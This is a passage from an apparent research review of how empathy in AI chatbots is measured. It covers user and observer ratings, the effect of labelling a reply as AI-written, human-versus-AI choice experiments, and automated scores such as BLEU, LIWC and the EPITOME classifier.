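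Concannon and Tomalin preferred outside observers because several can score the same transcript. They adapted a scale that observers use to rate therapists and added an item about implausible claims of personal experience, such as a chatbot saying that chamomile tea helps it sleep. They had not yet validated the scale. Their argument is a good reason to use observers when comparing two systems, but observers can agree about a transcript and still be wrong about how the user felt.

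### Rating each reply and the whole conversation

Researchers can ask recipients about each reply, a whole conversation, or weeks of use. *SENSE-7* did all three. It recruited employees of a large technology company, gave each person one of four AI assistants without saying which, and asked them to use it whenever they needed help over about four weeks. The 109 people who finished contributed 695 conversations, on subjects including writing tasks, a difficult boss, and a lawsuit against a sister.

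Before each conversation, the worker recorded the topic, their mood and how much empathy they wanted. Afterwards they rated every reply in the transcript from "Very poor" to "Very good", then rated the conversation as a whole. Rating afterwards avoids interrupting the conversation, but it means workers already know how the conversation ended when they rate the first reply.

The ratings covered seven dimensions. Two were whether the assistant understood the user's feelings and whether it understood their perspective and goals. The other five were whether its response suited the moment (for instance, by holding back advice until the user wanted it), expressed concern and a wish to help, showed curiosity, took account of the user's particular circumstances, and brought back details from earlier.

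Workers could also mark empathy as irrelevant to a reply, and they treated it as relevant in 45.9% of the 6,997 turns. An outside reader who must rate every reply from 1 to 5 cannot record that empathy is irrelevant.

The seven ratings rose and fell together closely. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.96 for individual replies and 0.94 for whole conversations. The seven dimensions may be aspects of one quality, or workers may have formed a general impression and matched all seven ratings to it. Alpha would be high in either case. Still, in 8.4% of the turns with all seven ratings, a worker gave a poor mark on one dimension and a good mark on another.

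People may also have learned from the questionnaire what to look for. The researchers showed workers definitions of the seven dimensions before each conversation, and one worker wrote that they had first imagined empathy as saying "wow that sounds really hard, I am so sorry". After reading the definitions and trying the assistant, this person wanted something subtler. The highest-rated assistant was a version of GPT-4 whose instructions included questions based on the same seven dimensions. It scored 0.35 to 0.47 points higher than the other three on the five-point scale. This shows that instructions can raise this score, but not that they make an assistant more empathic by every definition.

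### What the user brings to the rating

*SENSE-7* describes judgements of empathy as highly individual, and its data support this, though the pattern is slightly odd. Workers who trusted AI more gave higher ratings, while those more interested in using AI every day gave lower ones. But the workers' own empathy, their gender, their mood beforehand and the topic had no clear effect on the overall rating. Workers wanted much more empathy when they brought a personal problem than when they wanted information, but the amount they wanted did not predict their rating either.

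All the measured factors together, including the choice of assistant, accounted for about 29% of the variation in ratings. Adding each worker's identity raised this to about 50%. So roughly a fifth of the variation came from lasting differences between workers that the questionnaires didn't measure, and researchers can't easily correct for those differences.

The workers' comments give some idea of what a transcript leaves out. One worker typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning to adopt leadership skills, and got an answer about adopting a child. The same worker marked replies down for lacking videos, which they had never asked for. Another praised a standard disclaimer about simplified examples because it suggested that the assistant had considered the request from several angles. An outside reader would probably have scored all of these replies differently, with good reason, because they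 would have seen only the text.

GPT-4o also had difficulty matching the users' ratings. Given the seven definitions and 672 of the transcripts, it produced scores that had a rank correlation of 0.37 with those ratings. It picked the right grade out of five 48.7% of the time. Always answering "Very good" would have been right 47% of the time, because 314 of the conversations had that grade.

### One poor reply

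When a worker had rated at least one reply "Poor" or "Very poor" on any dimension, their rating of the whole conversation was 0.66 points lower, after adjustment for the other factors. That is a larger drop than a simple average would suggest. In a conversation with ten replies, changing one rating from 4 to 1 lowers the average by only 0.3 points.

Some of the comments make the drop plausible. When the worker who was suing a sister said they felt guilty and heartbroken, the assistant said it was sorry but unable to provide the help they needed, and suggested talking to a mental health professional or a trusted person. The worker understood the recommendation but called the exchange a cry for help "met with 'I can't help you'". Another worker asked for a short introduction to include in an email and received five paragraphs. The worker complained, received five more, and gave up.

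This is still an association. The same person made both ratings a few minutes apart, and some of these conversations may have contained several poor replies. A conversation that is going badly overall is also more likely to include a reply that earns a low mark. To test for causation, an experiment would have to insert a poor reply into randomly chosen conversations. If the effect appeared there too, an evaluation that averages scores for separate replies would be overrating assistants that are usually good but occasionally very poor.

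Conversations with a poor reply were also longer, averaging 11.7 turns against 9.5 for the others. Concannon and Tomalin had already criticised the developers of XiaoIce, Microsoft's social chatbot, for treating the number of turns per session as a sign of empathy. They pointed out that people also play computer games all day, so long use isn't evidence of empathy. The *SENSE-7* figures indicate that a conversation can also run long because the user has to keep explaining what they meant.

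### Users who found chatbots less empathic

In the blind comparisons of the previous section, models usually scored above people. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy*, found that chatbots scored below people when users rated their own conversations. They analysed 155 text chats, 59 between two crowdworkers and 96 between a crowdworker and a chatbot. The crowdworkers had first read a news article and written a short essay about it. The chatbots, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were told to act like a highly empathetic person and write no more than two sentences at a time. Their messages were labelled "Bot:".

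Afterwards the workers rated, from 1 to 7, whether their partner "had genuine empathy". Human partners averaged 5.42 and chatbots 4.04. On other questions, scored from 0 to 4, the gap was widest for sharing the worker's emotions (2.37 for humans, 1.62 for chatbots) and narrowest for seeing the worker's point of view (2.66 and 2.33). Yet the workers felt just as close to the chatbots. The later half of the data included a question about overall quality, and there the workers rated the chatbot conversations higher.

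Several features of the study could explain why it disagrees with the blind comparisons. Someone who sees "Bot:" before each message may answer no on principle when asked whether the partner had *genuine* empathy, whatever the messages were like. The question about experiencing the same emotions invites the same answer. The two-sentence limit also ruled out the long, thorough model replies that had impressed outside readers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group of users who didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, so they can't separate the effect of that knowledge on the ratings from the effect of the messages.

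GPT-4o also scored the same conversations, without being given the partners' identities. Its average scores were 4.98 for humans and 4.10 for chatbots, so humans came out as more empathic, as they had in the users' ratings. But its scores for individual conversations were almost unrelated to the users' scores, with a correlation of 0.07 overall, 0.20 for human partners and 0.06 for chatbots. A scorer can correctly identify which group is more empathic on average and still be nearly useless for finding the conversations in which a user felt understood. GPT-4o could also guess who was a chatbot 61% of the time, so its scores may partly reflect machine-like wording.

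Five models trained to predict empathy did no better. Scores from three of them showed no significant difference between humans and chatbots. The other two were both from EPITOME. The one for interpretations scored the humans higher, and the one for emotional reactions scored the chatbots higher. If the users' lower ratings came mostly from the label, no scorer that uses only the words could be expected to reproduce them.

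### Changing the label and keeping the words

The cleanest way to measure how knowing the source affects ratings is to give everyone the same kind of reply and vary who they believe wrote it. Rubin and colleagues did this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote back. An AI wrote every reply. Those who thought a person had written the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic.

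Across the nine studies, participants also found replies labelled as human more supportive, and these replies left them with more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held for short and long replies and across different delays and language models. Participants who suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human had used AI also gave lower ratings.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study as a class project, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4. Among the 272 people in the final analysis, replies labelled as human were rated 0.47 standard deviations higher than replies labelled as AI. The write-up gives two conflicting sets of averages, but the human label scores higher in both. Every average is above 8 out of 10, so even people who believed that a machine had written to them thought the reply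 was very empathic.

These experiments used only AI text, so they can't show whether the label or the writing matters more. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall varied both. They took 65 of the patient questions Ayers and colleagues had collected, with the original physician and chatbot replies, and told each participant either that a physician had written the reply or that a chatbot had. Each of the 1,454 people in the analysis read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5.

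| | Participants believed a physician wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing the actual writer moved the average rating by about one point, and changing the stated writer moved it by about 0.3. There was no sign that the stated writer mattered more for one kind of text than the other. Coders who didn't know the source of the replies judged the physicians' writing far more hurried and found more validation and reassurance in the chatbot's. The actual writer would probably have mattered less if the physicians had written more carefully.

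The participants were standing in for patients, so their ratings only approximate a recipient's. The groups were also uneven. The researchers kept only people who passed their checks, including one on whether they correctly recalled the stated author. This left 978 who had read a "physician" reply and 476 who had read a "chatbot" reply, whereas random assignment normally gives groups of similar size. If the checks removed more people from one group, the remaining participants in the two groups may differ in how seriously they took the label.

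A study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) avoids the first problem because its participants described situations from their own lives and rated replies to them. According to the summary in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), AI replies did better on every measure, including how far people felt heard, and labelling a reply as human raised its empathy ratings. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found that outside readers can prefer AI text even when they know its source. AI replies also did better than those of trained crisis responders. In these studies the label reduced the AI replies' lead or left it in place, so the label alone probably can't explain the reversal that Liu and colleagues saw.

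### Is the label effect a bias?

The psychologist Anat Perry, a co-author of the nine-study paper, has argued that the source of a reply is part of what makes its empathy valuable. Wenger, who disagrees with some of her conclusions, explains the argument in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026). Empathy takes effort, and a person who makes that effort shows that the recipient matters. A program makes no such effort. On this account, the same words carry different information depending on who sent them. A recipient who feels less comforted by a reply labeled "AI" than by an equivalent one without the label has therefore understood the situation correctly, and the difference is not a prejudice to be removed by hiding the label.

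Others argue that the distinction between real and fake empathy is unhelpful and that researchers should ask whether the recipient feels comforted. Wenger and colleagues describe this view and its practical advantages: an AI doesn't tire of other people's troubles, and it is available to people who have nobody else to ask. But the view doesn't justify ignoring the effect of labelling a reply as AI-written. If the recipient's feelings are what count, and people feel less cared for when they know a machine is replying, then researchers should count that loss too.

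Schaich Borg and Read discuss accounts of care that require a carer with real feelings. If these accounts are right, a patient who knows that the carer is a program could rate its wording highly and still miss out on the health benefits of care.

The experiments don't settle the matter. Rubin and colleagues found that the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing emotions and caring, and Zhao found no significant effect on ratings of cognitive empathy. Perry's account predicts roughly this, because a program can work out what someone means without caring about them. A general dislike of machines ought to lower the ratings for understanding as well. On the other hand, the participants in the physician study also gave "chatbot" replies lower marks for quality and trust, which looks more like a general discount. (It may be a sensible one, since a physician's name on medical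 advice is evidence that the advice is right.)

Researchers can avoid some of the argument by deciding which phase of empathy they want to measure. To compare how well two systems express empathy, they should hide the source of each reply, because the source doesn't change the wording. They should reveal it if they want to know how a service will make its users feel, since those users will know the source. High ratings given without knowing the source are therefore a poor predictor of how users will feel.

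In the physician study, participants gave the highest average rating to chatbot text that they believed a physician had written. A clinic that cared only about recipients' ratings would therefore have a reason to deceive patients about who wrote its replies. Ruben and colleagues, however, call disclosure an ethical imperative, while accepting that it may reduce perceived empathy.

### Rating AI higher and choosing people

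Most of these studies assigned people a reply, but Wenger and colleagues let them choose between a human's and an AI's, and truthfully told them which was which. In three of their four experiments, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit a father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply from that source and rated it. They did this 16 or 20 times.

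In the fourth experiment, participants described six problems from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should reply to each, knowing that the researchers would obtain replies to two of them. Online strangers wrote the human replies and GPT-4o wrote the others. Participants then returned to rate the replies they received.

| Experiment | Participants | Human writers | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings |
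|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults online | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Highly rated amateurs and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 adults online | Online strangers | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column gives the difference in points on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, it combines six ratings, including how comforted and cared for people felt. In the others, it is based on ratings of the reply itself, and separate ratings of how heard people felt differed by nearly the same amount.

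Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for people is consistent but not overwhelming, since indifferent participants would have chosen the human half the time. About a quarter of the participants in the first and fourth experiments chose AI in most of their trials. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people can still prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

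The word "paradox" also suggests a sharper conflict than the design can show. Participants chose a source before they read any replies, so their choice wasn't a judgment of the text they later rated. They also rated only replies from the source they had picked. In the fourth experiment, AI replies therefore answered the problems people had decided to take to an AI, and human replies answered the rest, so some of the difference in ratings could come from the problems.

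The human writers' skill mattered. AI's lead in the ratings was smallest in the third experiment, which used the most carefully selected human replies, and participants chose humans most often in that experiment. Wenger and colleagues suggest that the better replies strengthened this preference. If so, ratings and choices are connected after all, though the experiments were separate and used different situations.

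The researchers also tested Perry's idea about effort by asking participants how much effort had gone into each reply. Participants gave higher empathy ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort, and the link was generally stronger for human writers, which supports her idea. But they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans in all four experiments. They may have judged the AI as if it were a person, or taken a long and careful reply as a sign of work. In the first experiment, people who saw relatively more effort in the human replies chose humans slightly more often, by about three percentage points for each point of difference on the five-point effort scale.

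In all four experiments, the human writers were strangers to the people who received their replies. Cameron says in the Penn State interview that he might accept a less skilful reply from a close friend because the friend knows him. None of the experiments offered a choice between a close friend and a language model, which is probably the choice most people have in mind when they say they would prefer a human.

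### Do the ratings predict anything else?

The best evidence that recipients' ratings matter comes from psychotherapy. In the meta-analysis mentioned in the first section, Elliott and colleagues compared ratings of therapists' empathy by clients, observers and the therapists. Clients' ratings predicted the outcome of therapy best, though only slightly better than observers' ratings, and therapists' ratings predicted it least well. This supports asking the recipient, but it doesn't prove that feeling understood helped clients improve, because clients who are already improving may well rate their therapist more favourably.

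There is less evidence about chatbots, and it has the same weakness to a greater degree. In *SENSE-7*, the overall empathy rating correlated at 0.62 with feeling that the task had succeeded and at 0.60 with wanting to use the assistant again. These correlations are strong, but people gave all the ratings in one questionnaire at one time, and someone pleased with an answer about a spreadsheet may give high marks on every question. The workers also reported their mood before and after each conversation, and a link between empathy ratings and a change in mood would be somewhat harder to attribute to general satisfaction with the answer.

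Liu and colleagues found that perceived empathy predicted conversation quality less well for chatbots than for people. Each extra point of general empathy was associated with 0.37 more points of quality on a five-point scale when the partner was human, and about half that when the partner was a chatbot. Many people evidently had good conversations with chatbots they did not find very empathic.

The ratings predicted people's choices even less accurately. A researcher who had only the average ratings from Wenger and colleagues' experiments would have wrongly predicted that most people would pick AI.

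Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* that there is not yet good evidence that high ratings go with better care over time. They also describe a randomised survey experiment in the United States in which people who read physicians' profiles reported less trust and less intention to seek care when the profile mentioned AI-assisted diagnosis. The experiment concerned diagnosis and measured only what people said they would do, but it suggests that knowing about the AI can affect more than empathy ratings.

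## Scores from word overlap, word lists and phrase patterns

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and a second group of raters won't reproduce the first group's scores exactly. Researchers who build dialogue systems therefore also use programs that score a reply by simple arithmetic on its words. Some programs compare the reply with one a person wrote, while others count words from a list or look for set phrases.

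### Overlap with a reference reply

BLEU dates from 2002, when engineers needed a quick way to grade machine translations. It compares a system's text with a reference text by a person and counts the words, and short runs of words, that the two share. In dialogue research the reference is usually the reply that a person actually gave at that point in the conversation. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, set out the general formula. For runs of up to two words it comes to:

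BLEU-2 = b × √(P₁ × P₂)

P₁ is the share of the reply's single words that also occur in the reference, and P₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words. The factor b lowers the score of replies that are shorter than the reference. The most common version uses runs of up to four words. ROUGE-L, which comes from research on automatic summaries, instead finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

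Suppose a friend answered the message about the father's scan with "I'm so sorry. Waiting is awful, and I hope the news is good." If that reply is the reference, two other replies would score as follows.

| Reply | Words shared with the reference | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which result are you dreading most?" | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| "I'm so sorry. Traffic is awful, and I hope the parking is good." | 11 of 13 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

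The first reply is a sensible question and the second is nonsense. Word overlap works tolerably for translation because two good translations of a sentence tend to share many words, but two good answers to a worried person may share none.

BERTScore is meant to compare meanings. It uses a language model called BERT to turn each word into a list of numbers, then matches words in the reply with similar words in the reference, as *TOOL-ED* (2024) describes. "Dreading" might earn some credit for resembling "awful". But the friend chose to sympathise, so a reply that asks a question instead can still score lower.

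Distinct-n needs no reference. It measures variety by dividing the number of different words, or runs of n words, in a system's output by the total number of words. Words picked at random from a dictionary would therefore score very high.

### Do overlap scores follow human judgement?

Liu, Lowe and colleagues compared these scores with people's ratings of each reply's quality. On Twitter conversations, BLEU-2 had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the ratings and ROUGE-L 0.12. On technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, the researchers could not distinguish any score's correlation from zero. The human judges agreed with one another far more closely, with a correlation of about 0.95 between the ratings of two randomly split groups.

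Some of BLEU's modest success on Twitter also came from matching punctuation and very common words. When the researchers removed these, the correlation for BLEU-2 fell to 0.20.

Those ratings concerned general quality, but *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) published BLEU scores beside human ratings of empathy. The paper introduced EmpatheticDialogues, the set of crowdworkers' conversations that Welivita and Pu later used. Some of the systems it tested wrote replies, and others picked them from existing ones. The researchers used BLEU to compare each system's replies with what the human listener had written, and crowdworkers rated samples for empathy from 1 to 5.

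Across the 14 systems with both scores, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.7 between BLEU and readers' empathy ratings, largely because systems that had not used the new conversations did badly on both. Among the eight systems with BLEU scores between 5.88 and 6.27 out of 100, the one with the highest BLEU score had the lowest empathy rating, 3.25. The system with the highest empathy rating of the eight, 4.03, scored 6.18 on BLEU, and its rating was close to the 4.19 that readers gave the human replies. BLEU apparently separated systems that had picked up the general style of the dataset from those that had not, but it was little help in choosing among those that had.

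Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, write that Rashkin and colleagues relied on BLEU to measure empathy. That is a little unfair, since Rashkin and colleagues also collected at least 100 human ratings per system and warned that automated scores don't always match human judgement.

*FEEL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported a worse result for word overlap. People compared seven emotional-support systems in pairs on ten topics, judging five qualities including empathy, and the researchers used the wins and losses to rank the systems on each topic. The rankings from BLEU, ROUGE and a related score called METEOR all correlated negatively with the human rankings, with coefficients between −0.03 and −0.33. With only seven systems, this is weak evidence that people prefer systems with lower overlap scores, but it gives no support for using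 those scores.

The best recent evidence in favour of such scores concerns BERTScore. *ER-EDF* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue systems, had annotators choose the more empathically appropriate of two replies. Two scores derived from BERTScore were higher for the chosen reply about 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate was 82% on one dataset and 69% on another. The researchers tested the margin between replies against the annotators' choices for one score, and found a correlation of only about 0.25. A score like this may help compare two systems over thousands of replies, but it will often be wrong about a single reply.

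### Word lists and phrase rules

An emotion lexicon is a list of words with a score for each. The NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon, for example, rates the intensity of about 10,000 terms from 0 to 1, with "outrage" scoring higher than "irritated". A program looks up each word of a reply and combines the scores. Because it scores words separately, "I'm not worried about you" and "I'm worried about you" get nearly the same result.

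Phrase rules go a step further and look for several words together. Here is a small invented set:

| Phrase in the reply | Points |
|---|---|
| "I understand" | 1 |
| "sorry to hear" | 1 |
| "here for you" | 1 |

Phrase matching wrongly gives a point for empathy to a shop assistant who writes "I understand the return policy". It gives none to "Thursday must feel a long way off", written to someone waiting for scan results, although that reply shows the writer has thought about what the wait is like. "I'm sorry to hear that" gets a point even when the user has just announced a new job, where it would sound baffling or rude.

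That last kind of error is plausible, since one of the systems that Rashkin and colleagues tested replied "I'm glad to hear that" to a message about someone coming to the door with a gun. A rule that treats "glad to hear" as a sign of warmth would have counted this reply as warm.

An engineer can patch such rules. If "I understand" has to come before "how you feel", the return policy example no longer scores, but "I understand how you feel, but rules are rules" does. Patching a rule applied only to the reply can't fix the new job example, because the mistake is in how the reply fits the message. Adding phrases reduces misses but usually creates more false positives.

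Rules for detecting a *lack* of empathy have similar trouble. In *EmoStance*, Jin, Ge and Tian (2026) used one to flag generic replies. It flagged any reply that matched fixed patterns or had four tokens or fewer (a token is roughly a word or punctuation mark), so it would flag "Is Dad sleeping?" The rule flagged 41.9% of the replies from their own system. Yet when people compared that system with seven others on how specifically the replies used the conversation, they chose it 75.9% of the time. Jin and colleagues accept, however, that their system sometimes falls back on safe, short or formulaic phrases, and that the rule detected this.

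### Twenty-one systems and a single empathy score

*A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (2024) is the fullest examination of how researchers had been scoring empathetic dialogue systems. Of the 21 systems surveyed, 12 had BLEU scores. Nearly all also had human evaluations, usually by crowdworkers, who typically rated empathy, fluency and relevance. Only one of those ratings concerns empathy, which is why Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues object to relying on a single score.

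Their sharpest criticism uses an imaginary system that can produce only two sentences. It checks whether the user's message sounds positive or negative, then answers "I'm happy to hear that" or "I'm sorry to hear that". Researchers usually give single replies to different raters, so each rater would see one polite, fluent and relevant sentence and might well mark it as empathic, without finding out that the system gives everyone one of the same two answers.

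To see whether real systems behaved like this, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues analysed the nine systems with public code that were trained on EmpatheticDialogues, including the one from the original EmpatheticDialogues paper. They gave each system the same 5,255 prompts from the dataset's test conversations, along with the human conversation up to that point, so no system held a live conversation. They then compared the systems' replies with the human ones.

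They measured specificity with a formula from *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), which treats a rare word as a specific one:

IDF(w) = log(R / c)

NIDF(w) = (IDF(w) − lowest IDF) / (highest IDF − lowest IDF)

R is the number of replies in the dataset, and c is the number that contain the word w. The second line, normalized inverse document frequency, rescales the result to run from 0 for the most common word to 1 for the rarest. A reply's score is the average over its words. In an invented set of 10,000 replies, the most common word appears in 8,000 and the rarest in one. If "sorry" appeared in 2,000 of those replies and "portal" in two, "sorry" would score 0.15 and "portal" 0.92.

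All nine systems scored lower on specificity than people did. Most scored within 0.005 of the original system, and four scored below it, so adding emotion detectors and common-sense databases over several years had made little difference on this measure. The measure is crude, though. "Did he eat anything?" would score low because its words are common, even though it may be the right thing to ask, while an irrelevant remark about a rare disease would score highly.

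The researchers measured reflection, meaning how far a reply takes up and works on what the user expressed, with PAIR, a model trained to grade the replies of student counsellors. Six systems scored below the original one, and all but one scored below people. The people, who were crowdworkers, didn't score well either, which suggests that a system trained to imitate them won't learn much about reflection. The researchers caution that PAIR was trained on counselling and may misjudge ordinary chat.

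They also used emotion lexicons to test whether a reply matched the user's message in emotional intensity, pleasantness and arousal (how energised rather than sleepy the words are). Older systems often matched better than newer ones. A match may not always be desirable, since someone who is terrified may prefer a calm answer.

The clearest finding was about repetition. A program searched each system's replies for the phrase with the highest product of length and frequency, replaced it everywhere with a placeholder, and repeated this until no phrase occurred twice. The researchers then counted the different replies, or templates, that remained.

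| Source of replies | Different templates for 5,255 prompts | Different opening words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,201 | 407 |
| EmoCause | 4,795 | 759 |
| MIME | 4,719 | 17 |
| Original EmpatheticDialogues system | 2,614 | 37 |
| MoEL | 984 | 20 |
| KEMP | 925 | 10 |
| CEM | 795 | 23 |

CEM used each of its templates between six and seven times on average. It had more than two sentences to choose from, but it was much closer to the imaginary two-sentence system than anyone could have told from its human ratings.

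Repetition across users may not be a failure of empathy, since a nurse can say the same kind words to 20 families and each family hears them once. But a person who keeps talking to the same system will notice the repetition, and a reply that fits hundreds of different troubles probably contains little about any one of them.

Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no human study to test whether their measures follow perceived empathy. Their results establish that the systems wrote differently from people, and it takes a further argument to conclude that they were less empathic. The systems are also much smaller and older than current language models, which rarely repeat whole sentences so mechanically. (They do repeat the order in which they make their empathic moves, according to Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic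 responses*.)

### What simple counting is good for

A counting program found the repetition with almost no effort. No human reader in the usual set-up could have found it, because no reader sees 5,000 replies from one system. Anyone can rerun the program on the same replies and get the same result. If the result looks wrong, a critic can find the word or rule responsible.

These advantages matter most when the behaviour is narrow and can be recognised from its wording. A program can count question marks to estimate how often a system asks questions. It can search for phrases such as "when I lost my" to find a chatbot claiming experiences it can't have had, which Concannon and Tomalin wanted observers to look for. Such counts contain errors, but a reader can estimate how many by checking a sample by hand. A study of Reddit replies also used phrase matching to check another automated score.

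Problems start when someone gives a count a name that covers more than it measures. If a program counts questions per reply, calling the score "curiosity" instead of "questions per reply" adds an interpretation that the count can't support.

### LIWC and the language of feeling heard

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, is the best-known word-counting program in psychology. Hunter and Grant explain in *Is LIWC reliable efficient and effective* that it sorts words into categories and gives the percentage of a text's words in each. Most of its scores are percentages, so a reply doesn't score higher simply because it is longer. The program also combines categories into four summary scores, whose names suggest broader qualities.

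In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) applied those four scores to advice for people who had received abusive comments online. They collected 604 replies from members of the public, 648 from mental health professionals and 2,400 from four language models. GPT-4o rated the replies for perspective-taking, emotional validation and action orientation, and LIWC provided supporting evidence.

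| LIWC score | What raises it | Bergner and colleagues' reading | Models | Professionals | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical Thinking | Articles and prepositions | Perspective-taking | 35.8 | 25.6 | 21.8 |
| Authenticity | "I" and "me", present-tense verbs, emotional and conversational wording | Emotional validation | 46.2 | 36.2 | 28.7 |
| Emotional Tone | Positive emotion words | Emotional validation | 76.7 | 26.7 | 25.6 |
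| Clout | Confident, guiding language | Action orientation | 76.1 | 63.4 | 55.2 |

The models lead in every row, but the third column depends on several assumptions. Bergner and colleagues concede that Analytical Thinking is not a direct measure of perspective-taking. Articles and prepositions raise the score, and "The form is on the desk by the door" has many of them but takes nobody's perspective. Emotional Tone scores rise with cheerful wording, so "That sounds terrifying, and you didn't deserve it" might score lower because of "terrifying", the word that acknowledges the person's fear. A high Clout score suggests that the writer sounds sure of the advice, which a recipient may or may not want.

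A second experiment allows a partial check of the LIWC scores. Bergner and colleagues asked 431 people to imagine receiving one of the comments and then rate three replies to it, from GPT-4o, a professional and a member of the public. The participants felt most heard by GPT-4o's replies, in line with the LIWC scores. But they found the public's replies more validating than the professionals', at 4.38 against 4.07 out of 7, while the professionals scored higher on both LIWC measures of validation. The experiment used only 54 of the replies, so the mismatch may partly reflect which ones were selected. Even so, LIWC correctly identified the large difference but not the small one, much as BLEU did with the systems trained on EmpatheticDialogues.

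The same study also uses word matching in a more modest way. GPT-4o listed the coping strategies in each reply, and keyword rules sorted them into those that confront the problem and those that avoid it. About 65% of the models' suggestions confronted the problem, compared with 44% of the professionals' and 26% of the public's. The rules handled roughly 95% of the strategies. Readers can inspect the rules and dispute them. For example, the rules count blocking a harasser as avoidance and setting boundaries as confrontation, but many people would call blocking someone a way of setting a boundary.

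### Who still uses these scores

*MoEL* (2019) included BLEU "only as a reference" because the metric measures open-ended dialogue poorly. BLEU remains common in 2026, though papers interpret it in different ways.

*ES4R* (2026) makes the strongest claim for such scores, listing BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and Distinct-n as its primary automatic measures of how well a system generates empathetic responses, as *TOOL-ED* did two years earlier. *PRISM* (2026) treats higher BLEU and ROUGE scores as evidence of better generation and more relevant content, but gets its empathy scores from three researchers and GPT-4o. *STRIDE-ED* (2026) also assesses empathy separately, by having human readers compare the systems. It uses BLEU to measure relevance to the reference reply and Distinct-n to measure variety of vocabulary. Jin and colleagues call all such scores diagnostic indicators and include several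 mainly so that readers can compare the results with earlier work.

Their results show why a single overlap score is a poor basis for ranking systems. Their system ranked first of eight on BERTScore, but all eight scored between 0.62 and 0.65. On METEOR, it ranked second from last.

Word categories are also used to describe the style of language models' replies. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* used LIWC's Authenticity and Emotional Tone scores to supplement a content analysis of chatbot replies. *SONIC-O1* (2026), a test of models that interpret audio and video, went further and treated differences in LIWC categories as different "empathy strategies". One of those categories, Insight, counts words such as "realize" and "understand", so a summary that mentions someone who understands the return policy would raise the Insight score even if it expressed no empathy.

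## Classifiers trained on labelled examples of empathy

To build an empathy classifier, people label thousands of replies, and a model learns to predict their labels from the wording. Phrase rules cover only the phrases their writers thought of in advance, but a classifier can also use wording that nobody would have thought to list. How well it works depends on what the labellers marked, what sort of replies they read, and which cues the model learned from those replies.

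The best-known example is EPITOME, which includes a scoring scheme, a dataset and a classifier. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for online forums where untrained volunteers answer people in distress. All three parts concern expressed rather than perceived empathy, because Sharma and colleagues considered it difficult and ethically risky to ask the people who had sought help ("seekers") to rate the empathy they perceived.

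### Three mechanisms and three levels

EPITOME scores three mechanisms separately, each from 0 to 2. These examples all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: understanding of the seeker's feelings and experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
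| Explorations: interest in what the seeker has not said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply scores 0 on all three if it only gives advice ("Try talking to friends"), states facts or insults the seeker. Describing one's own similar experience counts as a strong interpretation.

Under these rules, the two replies about the father's scan in the first section would probably tie. In the first reply, "I'm so sorry" is a strong emotional reaction and "That sounds incredibly hard" closely resembles "This must be terrifying", so it gets 2, 2 and 0. The second reply expresses no warmth but interprets the refreshing and asks a specific question, so it gets 0, 2 and 2. Both total 4, so the difference shows only in the separate scores. The scheme is also limited because an interpretation can count as strong by naming a feeling or experience that would fit almost any trouble.

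### How people labelled the data

The posts came from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from 55 Reddit forums about mental health. Sharma and colleagues hired eight crowdworkers and trained them more thoroughly than usual. The training included practice examples, phone calls and corrections on trial posts. The crowdworkers read each post with its reply, chose a level for each mechanism, and highlighted the words that justified it. Average agreement between pairs of crowdworkers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69.

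They labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, and the levels came out very unevenly.

| Mechanism | None | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 5,690 | 3,844 | 609 |
| Interpretations | 7,178 | 293 | 2,672 |
| Explorations | 7,737 | 871 | 1,535 |

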